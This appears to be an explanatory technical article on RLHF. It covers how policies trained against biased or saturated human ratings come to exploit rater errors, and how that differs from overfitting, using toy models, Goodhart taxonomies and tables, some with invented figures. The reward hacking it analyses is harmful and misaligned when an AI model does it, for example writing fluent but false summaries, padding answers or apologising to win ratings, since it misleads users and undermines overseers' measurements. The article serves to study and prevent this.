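# Optimising against saturated or biased human feedback, and how it differs from overfitting

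## What is being optimised when a model is trained on human ratings?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down in advance what makes an output good, but people can choose between two outputs. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and is now one of several stages of training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow requests from worked examples, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with answers that a program can check. RLHF is used mostly for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

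Ratings stand in for what the developers want. At first, a model trained to score well with raters usually gets better at what the raters were meant to reward. But when raters can no longer tell better outputs from worse ones, or when they share a habit that has little to do with quality, such as liking long answers, further training can raise the score only through the raters' mistakes. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. It has a different cause from overfitting, the statistical problem of fitting a small sample too closely, though the two are easy to confuse.

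For example, a language model writes two summaries of a newspaper article, which reports that a town council has postponed a new tram line until 2028. Summary A reports the postponement in one flat sentence. Summary B reads better but wrongly says that the council has cancelled the line. A rater who has not read the article has to pick one.

### Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already attempt the task, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on good examples. Given a prompt x (here, the article and a request to summarise it), the model assigns a probability to every possible output y. This distribution is the policy, written π(y | x). The starting model's policy is called the reference policy, π_ref.

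Raters then compare outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. Their raters had an easier job than the one in the tram example. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities. They then compared the summaries and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale.

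Raters are asked to compare answers rather than score them because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. But a comparison carries only relative information. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

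The next step turns choices into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired contests from 1952. Under this formula every output has a hidden score, and the chance that a rater picks one output over another depends only on the gap between their scores. With H(x, y) for the score behind the raters' choices:

P(B preferred to A | x) = exp(H(x, B)) / [exp(H(x, A)) + exp(H(x, B))] = σ(H(x, B) − H(x, A))

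Here exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show whether both summaries are excellent or both are terrible.

Nobody observes H directly. Developers estimate it with a reward model, R(x, y), typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. They adjust R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all comparisons of

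−log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

where y_w is the output that the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. If raters mostly pick summaries like B over summaries like A, fitting pushes B's score above A's.

The reward model can then score outputs that no person has seen. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy for a million episodes, each producing a new summary, and raters could not have scored the summaries fast enough.

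### Training the policy against the reward model

In the last step the policy changes so as to earn more reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[R(x, y)] is the average reward over the training prompts and the outputs that π produces for them. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the same outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on outputs that π_ref rarely produces. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. They included the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

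This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out along with the rest of the standard procedure:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward / penalty strength). Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one.

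Suppose A and B are the only possible summaries, the starting model writes the false summary B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores B one point above A.

| Penalty strength β | Factor by which B gains on A | Probability of B after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

As β shrinks, the one-point lead stays the same but the penalty weakens, so a false summary that was rare becomes nearly certain. The facts in the article can affect the result only through R and the starting model's probabilities, π_ref. If R gave A and B the same score, their relative odds would stay the same as under π_ref, however small β became.

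Real training runs only approximate this solution. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes many small updates based on sampled outputs. Ziegler and colleagues tested PPO on a task with a known reward function, for which they could estimate the best attainable reward. After two million samples the policy was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to optimise the same objective directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their method still defines R implicitly, as β times the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy (up to a constant for each prompt), so the distinctions below apply there too.

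### The goal, the rating and the prediction

Three quantities have come into play, and it pays to keep them apart:

- U is the intended goal: how good the output is by the standard the developers care about. For the tram article, this is how faithfully the summary conveys the article to someone who will read only the summary.
- H is the rating that people would give, averaged over the pool of raters and under the conditions in which they really work, including whatever they have not read.
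- R is the reward model's prediction of that rating.

Policy training raises R. The developers want U. The error between them splits into two parts:

U − R = (U − H) + (H − R)

Writing U − R as (U − H) + (H − R) separates two errors that have different sources. U − H is the raters' error in judging quality, and H − R is the reward model's error in predicting their ratings.

We can put numbers on the tram summaries, each measuring B's lead over A. By the intended goal, B is three points worse, so U = −3. Raters without the article like B's prose, and their choices imply H = 0.8, meaning 69% of them pick B. The reward model slightly overestimates this lead, giving R = 1. The total error, U − R, is −4, of which U − H contributes −3.8 and H − R contributes −0.2. A reward model that matched the raters' preferences perfectly would remove only the −0.2.

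The same split appears in real data. Stiennon and colleagues found an H − R error when they had people make small edits to improve summaries. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two main reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model was therefore more biased towards longer summaries than the evaluators were.

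Ziegler and colleagues encountered U − H when their summarisation policy learned to copy, taking whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred its output to human-written reference summaries on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The reward model had predicted the raters correctly, since they did choose these summaries. The researchers concluded that the raters were judging something other than the quality they wanted the model to learn, perhaps because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. That shortcut had some basis, since by the researchers' own count 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying policy were accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained on the reference summaries. But they called it "perilous" to evaluate such a policy with the same pool of raters, because a good result shows only that training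 has fitted those raters.

The standard statistical account implicitly assumes that U equals H. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey a version in which one unobserved reward both measures an output's quality and generates the raters' choices. They add that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward.

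U is also imprecise. Stiennon and colleagues defined the goal as summaries that they themselves judged to be good, but on one set of comparisons they agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

### Overfitting

The textbook chapter *Generalization* describes overfitting as "fitting closer to our training data than to the underlying distribution". To detect it, developers train a model on part of their data, then compare its performance on that part (the training data) with its performance on the rest, which it has not seen (the held-out data). A companion chapter, *Generalization in Deep Learning*, calls the difference the generalisation gap and uses the term overfitting when that gap is large.

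Suppose a reward model predicts the rater's choice in 95% of the comparisons it trained on but only 70% of held-out ones. It may have learned coincidences in the training sample. For example, if three summaries that mentioned trams happened to win, the model might score summaries higher for containing the word "tram". New ratings would expose the error. Both OpenAI teams took the usual precaution of making a single pass through the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues said they did this to avoid overfitting to a small amount of human data.

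In the split above, this sort of overfitting belongs to H − R, because the held-out choices come from the same raters as the training choices. Other errors also contribute to H − R. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes overfitting during reward-model training from approximation error, which arises when the reward model cannot represent the preferences. Stiennon and colleagues noted that their reward model was trained on a relatively narrow range of summaries, and a policy may produce summaries outside that range as it trains.

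### Random error, rater bias and saturated feedback

Averaging ratings from several people reduces random errors, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, but not errors that the raters share. Stiennon and colleagues found that single raters agreed with the researchers on 72% of a shared set of comparisons, while the majority choice of three raters agreed on 77%. If each rater had a 72% chance of agreeing with the researchers on every comparison, and their errors were independent, the majority would have agreed on 81%. Shared mistakes could explain the shortfall, but so could differences in difficulty between comparisons or the researchers' own inconsistency.

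Rater bias is systematic error that raters share. Averaging more ratings does not remove it, and can make a wrong answer look more certain. If each rater in the tram example has a 60% chance of picking the false summary, a majority of three raters picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters picks it about 98% of the time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this reasoning to raters' working conditions. A large dataset will dilute the effect of stress if it moves judgements in scattered directions around a stable preference, but not if it persistently moves them in the same direction, even when raters work independently. The paper proposes a way to test whether stress biases preference data, but has not shown that it does. The statistical point holds whatever the source of the bias. Lambert's list of biases known to affect preference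 data includes the influence of an answer's opening words, length, formatting, and agreement with the user's existing beliefs.

Feedback is saturated (a description here, not a standard technical term) when ratings no longer separate better from worse, by the intended goal, among the outputs the model now produces. Saturation depends on both the raters and the outputs. For example, a rater might compare two summaries of an article about a tram line without having read the article. Early in training, one summary might be garbled and the other readable, so the rater can choose correctly. Later, both are fluent and differ only in whether they say the council postponed the line or cancelled it. The same rater, though just as careful, can no longer tell which summary is better.

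Automatic measures of quality can saturate in the same way. ROUGE, for example, scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with human raters about 57% of the time on samples from their supervised models, but about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on samples from the model trained with human feedback.

For human raters, the evidence is less direct. Researchers on the same project agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a supervised model's summary and a human-written one, and on about 65% of the hardest, between two samples from a single RLHF-trained policy. Saturation might explain the drop, but agreement would also fall if the two summaries were equally good, in which case the raters have missed nothing. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the ratings are accurate, because raters who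 cannot check the tram story may all choose the longer summary.

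## Why does further optimisation turn from quality to rater errors?

Policy training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether they score well because they are good or because they appeal to a bias. Once raters cannot see the remaining faults, fixing them does not raise the score, so further gains in score have to come from other things that raters like.

### A model in which raters stop noticing quality

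A small mathematical model shows how this works. Give each output a quality q and a surface appeal s. For the tram summaries, q runs from producing readable sentences up to getting the postponement right, while s covers such things as a confident tone. Raters recognise improvements in quality only up to a level of 2, and they add half a point for each point of appeal:

H = min(q, 2) + 0.5s

The developers value quality without limit. For them each point of appeal costs half a point, say because a confident tone makes readers trust the summary more than they should:

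U = q − 0.5s

This example assumes that the reward model predicts ratings perfectly, so R = H and all the error comes from the raters. In the starting policy, q and s are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Training can shift their averages, and moving them to q and s gives a KL divergence of (q² + s²)/2 from the starting policy. To keep the algebra simple, the ceiling applies to average quality.

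If the penalty strength β is 1/L, the KL-penalised objective becomes

min(q, 2) + 0.5s − (q² + s²)/(2L)

A larger L means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation. Below the ceiling, a small increase in average quality, q, raises the rating one for one, while the penalty grows at the rate q/L. Raising q therefore adds more to the rating than to the penalty until q = L. Appeal, s, raises the rating half as much, so raising it helps only until s = 0.5L. Once q reaches the ceiling of 2, more quality would add to the penalty but not to the rating, so q stays there. Appeal has no ceiling, so s keeps growing with L. The best policy is q = min(L, 2) and s = 0.5L.

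| L | Quality q | Appeal s | KL divergence | Rating H | Intended goal U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Up to L = 2, the rating and the goal rise together. The goal grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Experiments show roughly the same pattern early on, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Beyond L = 2, all movement goes into appeal, and every point added to the rating lowers the goal by a point. At L = 8, the raters score the policy higher than ever, but its goal value has fallen back to zero, the same as the untrained policy's. Optimising beyond that makes the policy worse than the untrained one.

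The policy exploits the raters' bias from the start, since s grows even at small L. The gap between rating and goal is 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 in the four rows, so it is already widening while the goal improves. A widening gap therefore does not mean that training has started to do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a stricter test for over-optimisation, which requires the proxy score to rise from one step to the next while independently assessed performance falls. It adds that this test misses some cases, because an exploit can be present from the beginning or can raise the score without changing quality.

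The ratings also don't show the turning point. On a graph of rating against KL divergence, the slope is 1/L both before and after L = 2, so the curve flattens smoothly through the point where the goal peaks.

The result doesn't depend on the fixed ceiling on average quality, which is artificial. If the ceiling applied to each output separately, average quality would level off near 2.4 instead of stopping at 2, but appeal would still grow as 0.5L and the goal would still start to fall.

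### What bias does without the ceiling

If the ceiling is removed but the bias stays, the rating becomes H = q + 0.5s. The best policy then has q = L and s = 0.5L, which gives a rating of 1.25L and a goal of 0.75L, so both rise as long as L does. At a KL divergence of 10 the goal is 3, whereas with the ceiling it had fallen back to 0. Bias alone therefore need not cause a reversal, even when the policy learns to supply the surface appeal that raters like. In this example it makes progress less efficient, because each extra point of rating adds only 0.6 of a point to the goal.

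A larger bias could do more damage. If raters gave b points for each point of appeal, and each point of appeal lowered the goal by c points, the goal would be (1 − bc)L. When bc is above 1, the goal falls from the first step. The goal doesn't rise and then fall in either case, because that requires the change in the goal per point of rating to shift during training, as it does with the ceiling.

The goal declines in the table only because raters both stop noticing quality at the ceiling and still reward something that works against the goal. If they gave no credit for appeal, the policy would stop at a quality of 2. If they rewarded only harmless appeal, the goal would level off at 2 while the rating kept rising.

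### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". This observation, now known as Goodhart's law, does not explain why the regularity collapses or how bad the result is. Later work has tried to determine both.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which correspond to the two versions of the model above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes regressional Goodhart to an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal, as when a basketball team picks its players by height alone. This seems the easiest kind to deal with, because anyone who knows how strong the correlation is can discount the score accordingly. Without the ceiling, a developer who had measured the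 exchange rate of 0.6 could predict the goal's value at any level of optimisation.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outside the range in which the correlation held. The ceiling causes this. A developer who still applied the 0.6 at a rating of 4 would expect a goal value of 2.4, but it is actually 0. *Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

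In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model learns to favour length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. According to the paper, its experiments were unlikely to capture this because the models were too weak, and its results should not be extrapolated to models capable of it.

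*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two severities of Goodhart's law: weak, when over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, and strong, when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to four outcomes. It models the proxy as the goal plus an error, keeps only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and raises that threshold indefinitely.

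| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

When goal and error both follow bell curves, the outcome is benign as long as the goal varies more than the error does. With a for the goal's variance, b for the error's and c for their covariance, the goal's average among the selected outputs approaches

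(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × threshold

The covariance c cannot exceed √(ab) in size, so when a is larger than b, the numerator is positive even if the errors favour bad outputs. In the model without a ceiling, for example, a = 1.25, b = 1 and c = −0.5, and the formula again gives 0.6.

In the benign outcome, ratings can lose nearly all their correlation with quality among the outputs that survive selection, simply because those outputs all have similar ratings, while stricter selection still improves the goal. A weak correlation among a model's current outputs therefore does not prove that further optimisation is useless.

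### When the score leaves out something valuable

In the ceiling model, raters reward something harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that optimisation can be ruinous even when the proxy rewards only good things, provided it leaves others out.

Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, and a person's utility increases with each one. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor. Resources are limited, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. An AI system receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it increases this proxy until it approaches the highest value the resources allow.

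If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, lowering it a little would free resources for an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy could still go up and the process would not have finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and no value can fall below zero. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four values are 5. It then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy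 rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.

In this example the floor of zero limits the damage. The main theorem concerns unlimited damage, and it rests on two conditions:

- For any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and limited in extent. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
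- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of utility, however bad, a low enough floor guarantees that optimisation eventually brings utility to that level or lower. The guarantee covers every fixed proxy that omits an attribute and every method of optimising it. Compactness is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxy can rise to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

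Diminishing returns make the set compact if the utility gained by spending a little more of the resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as that attribute grows. The proof also assumes that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, and that the cost of increasing an attribute never gets close to zero.

The same paper explains why optimisation often helps at first. Small improvements in the proxy increase utility if the proxy contains the attributes on which extra resources currently do the most good, and the system lowers omitted attributes only when this allows an improvement in the proxy. In the recommendation example, this holds until all four attributes reach 5, when extra resources do equal good on each. A system that leaves the omitted attributes untouched avoids the later decline if the proxy values its own attributes as the person does, because any gain in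 the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. If people keep replacing the proxy as priorities change, they can make many small improvements in succession.

For human feedback, an aspect of quality that raters cannot judge acts as an omitted attribute. A summary has limited room, so a smooth opening leaves less space for the qualification that the tram line is only late. But the theorem fits this case imperfectly, because it includes no KL penalty and concerns optimisation taken to its limit. It also depends on competition between attributes, which may be slight early in training, when a policy that gets better at reading articles can write summaries that are both more fluent and more accurate. The theorem therefore describes the end result of unlimited optimisation of a fixed proxy, and a particular training run may stop long before reaching it.

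### Can a KL penalty contain the errors?

Developers include the KL penalty partly in the hope that a policy kept near its starting point will not find the worst errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether this works depends on how often the starting policy produces outputs with very large errors. In the notation used so far, the paper models the reward as R = U + X, where X is the total error. The mathematics is the same whether X comes from the raters or from the reward model.

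A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Financial returns are an example. A bell curve is light-tailed, and values far from its centre almost never occur.

If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, another policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, by producing outputs with enormous rewards slightly more often. Suppose the probability that an output's reward exceeds x is 1/x³, for x of 1 or more. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs achieves the same gain with a KL divergence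 of 0.0003. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5.

Such a policy hardly differs from the starting one, so its outputs are hardly better. When the goal is light-tailed and the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, the goal stays at about its starting value while the reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though in their theorem the policy fails to improve and need not become worse.

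Heavy tails also undermine the exact solution for the optimal policy, which weights each output by exp(R/β). When rewards are heavy-tailed, these weights sum to infinity for every β, so no optimal policy exists. It is less certain what training would find. Kwa and colleagues point out that the useless policies are only one family among those that score highly, and they think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together, which leaves room for progress on the goal. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold the KL divergence to a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. With a fixed target, a policy can make its exploits more extreme only by using them less often or giving up some quality elsewhere, and giving up quality lowers the reward less once the reward is large.

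If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, the goal value that the optimal policy achieves rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Under a fixed cap on the KL divergence, a light-tailed goal can rise only by a limited amount, whatever the distribution of the errors.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately like a bell curve. The smaller model's rewards for random strings of tokens did too, but Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for so large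 a divergence. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not prove it, because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings and a reward model's scores do not show how human raters' own errors are distributed.

### Errors that depend on quality

If errors are light-tailed, the theorem predicts steady improvement, but in experiments with reward models, performance on the goal rose and then declined. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of the goal, because the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make outputs worse. They acknowledge that the reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

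The ceiling model supports the first explanation. Its errors are light-tailed, yet the goal still falls, because appeal raises the rating but harms the goal, and because quality above 2 doesn't raise the rating further. But dependence doesn't always make the goal fall. Without the ceiling, the errors still favour worse outputs, yet the goal rises throughout.

Rater errors can stop progress even if they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues use an example to show why it isn't enough to assume something weaker than independence between errors and quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Raters judge very good and very bad outputs exactly, but their errors on middling outputs, between −1 and 1, have a standard deviation of 2. Among the outputs that score above 6, middling ones with lucky errors outnumber excellent ones by more than a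 million to one. Stricter selection increases this imbalance, so the average quality of the selected outputs never rises above the middling range.

Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a more damaging case, in which errors are heavy-tailed and the large ones occur mostly on low-quality outputs. Selecting for a high score then drives the goal to its minimum. They also found that lighter tails made the decline faster, the reverse of the pattern when error and goal are independent. Doubling the threshold eventually cuts the goal to a quarter when their tail parameter is 3, and to an eighth when it is 4, which gives a lighter tail.

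Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further, arguing that strong Goodhart effects are plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that developers need to limit optimisation because they cannot locate the turning point in advance. The mathematics does not establish that default. Optimising an imperfect score can improve quality indefinitely, as in the model without a ceiling, and not knowing which case applies is not evidence for the worst one. The paper's argument about the turning point is stronger, because even in the ceiling model developers cannot find that point from the ratings. They need an independent measurement of the goal, which raters who have reached their ceiling cannot provide.

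## How does this differ from overfitting?

When a model's reward keeps rising while its outputs get worse, developers often suspect overfitting, for which the standard remedy is more data. More ratings help if the reward model has fitted noise in a small sample, but not if the raters themselves prefer the worse outputs. A reward model may also predict ratings accurately for the kind of output it was trained on, then fail on new kinds of output that the policy starts producing later. This resembles overfitting, but extra ratings of the old outputs do little to fix it.

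### One symptom, three causes

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training against such a model pushes a policy to apologise more. The behaviour alone does not reveal what went wrong, because at least three causes could produce it:

- Overfitting: in the sample of comparisons, the apologetic response happened to win more often. Raters have no general liking for apologies, and a second sample would probably not show one.
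- Distribution shift, a change in the kind of output that the reward model has to score: raters liked the apologies they saw, say because each one came with a correction. The policy now apologises in every paragraph with nothing to correct. No rater has seen such outputs, and raters would dislike them.
- Rater bias: raters like apologies even when they add nothing, perhaps because a polite answer seems more careful. The reward model has predicted their choices correctly.

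Overfitting and distribution shift both contribute to H − R, the error in predicting ratings. An overfitted reward model mispredicts fresh ratings even of the old outputs, while distribution shift causes errors only on the new outputs. Rater bias is part of U − H, so it remains even when the reward model predicts ratings perfectly.

| Check | Overfitting | Distribution shift | Rater bias |
|---|---|---|---|
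| Held-out ratings of old outputs | The reward model predicts them clearly worse than its training ratings | It predicts them about as well | It predicts them about as well |
| More ratings of old outputs | The error shrinks | The error on new outputs mostly remains | The error remains and looks more certain |
| More raters from the same pool for each comparison | Helps, because there is less noise to fit | Little effect | The majority settles on the shared error |
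| Fresh ratings of new outputs | Often differ from the predictions | Differ from the predictions | Match the predictions |
| Better-informed judges of new outputs | Mostly agree with the raters | Mostly agree with the raters | Disagree with the raters and the reward model |

Held-out ratings are the usual test for overfitting, but developers need fresh ratings of the new outputs to distinguish distribution shift from rater bias. To find rater bias, they also need judges who know something the raters don't, such as what the article on the tram line reported.

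Several causes can operate at once. A developer can estimate their sizes by checking how often the reward model agrees with human choices in four settings. The percentages here are invented:

| Comparisons | Who chooses | Agreement with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs used in training | Raters | 82% |
| Old outputs held out of training | Raters | 74% |
| New outputs | Raters | 65% |
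| New outputs | Better-informed judges | 52% |

Agreement falls by 30 points from top to bottom. Overfitting accounts for 8 of them, the move to new outputs for 9, and the difference between raters and informed judges for 13.

A drop in agreement between the training and held-out ratings indicates overfitting. A low held-out figure alone does not, because if raters err at random 30% of the time, even a perfect reward model will agree with only 70% of individual ratings. Agreement may also fall on new outputs because they are closer to each other in quality than the old ones were, even if the reward model generalises well. Comparing the model's agreement with the raters' agreement among themselves helps to check for this. If the model agrees less with informed judges than with raters, this suggests that it has learned errors the raters share, since random rater errors would make a reasonably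 good model agree more with the judges.

### What more ratings cure and what they entrench

Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the better output, and raters err independently. The chance that a majority of five is right is the chance that three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

With 25 raters, the figure rises to about 98%. But if 60% of the pool shares an error about an item, such as assuming that the more fluent tram summary is the accurate one, a randomly picked rater has only a 40% chance of being right. By the same formula, a majority of five is then right about 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 15%. Adding raters makes the vote more likely to match whichever answer most of the pool prefers, even if that answer is wrong.

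A real dataset would contain both kinds of item. Suppose 80% of items are ordinary and 20% attract the shared error:

| Raters per item | Majority right on ordinary items | Majority right on items with the shared error | Right overall | Share of all mistakes that fall on shared-error items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 73% | 51% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 82% | 92% |

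Collecting more ratings raises the overall share of correct labels from 64% to 82%. (With many more raters, this falls back to 80%, because the majority becomes right on every ordinary item and wrong on all the others.) But the remaining mistakes are nearly all of one kind. Scattered mistakes give a policy little to exploit consistently, whereas it can learn to produce the fluent, false summaries that 60% of raters prefer.

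Reward models usually learn from individual choices instead of majority votes, but the result is similar. If 60% of raters choose the false tram summary, its lead under the Bradley-Terry formula is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. With 25 ratings of the pair, the standard error is also about 0.41, so the reward model could still favour the accurate summary by luck. With 2,500 ratings, the standard error is 0.04 and luck no longer matters. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, if the starting policy wrote the false summary 10% of the time, the optimal policy writes it 86% of the time.

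Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use illustrative numbers to work through a milder case, in which some shared condition shifts raters' preference for one response from 50% to 53%. This gives the response a lead of only 0.12 points, but policy training multiplies its odds by exp(0.12/β), or 11 when β is 0.05.

A shift in the average rating is different from correlation among raters, which makes the average less precise without moving it in any particular direction. Suppose 1,000 raters work in five groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of raters in the same group. A standard survey formula divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If the groups lean in different directions, adding more groups lets their errors cancel, so an error that counts as rater bias in a dataset from one contractor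 may behave like random error in a dataset from fifty contractors.

### What the statistical guarantees cover

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) explains formally why more ratings fix overfitting. For a fixed distribution of comparisons, the reward model that best fits the data converges to the "ground truth" reward as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. With limited data, the best fit can be far off. If a pair of outputs is compared only once, the training loss keeps falling as the preferred output's reward rises relative to the other's, so the best-fitting gap between them is infinite, even if a larger group of raters would have split 55 to 45.

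The ground truth in this result is the reward that generates the ratings. With human raters, that reward is H, so unlimited data brings R to H but does not change U − H. The result also assumes a fixed distribution of comparisons. Policy training changes which outputs the reward model has to score, and a dataset with very few outputs of some kind provides almost no information about how raters would judge them.

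Experiments that remove rater error by design support the point about sample size. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a large reward model labelled the comparisons in place of people, and its scores counted as the true scores. Smaller reward models trained on its labels did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the true score. One pass over four times as much data did substantially better, so the smaller models had needed more data rather than more training.

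*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* puts a limit on how much the extra information is worth. In its theoretical model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001, then 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and any KL divergence beyond 6.4 is wasted. Ten times as many comparisons raise these figures to 4.2 and 8.7. In experiments with a large reward model standing in for the raters, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Random errors in the labels left its form intact, as one would expect of errors that average out.

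The paper therefore recommends increasing the KL budget in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size. This is sensible advice about H − R, but risky if the raters are biased. In the ceiling model, the goal peaks at a KL divergence of 2.5 however many ratings developers collect. A developer who raised the budget from 6.4 to 8.7 because the dataset had grown would push the policy further past the peak.

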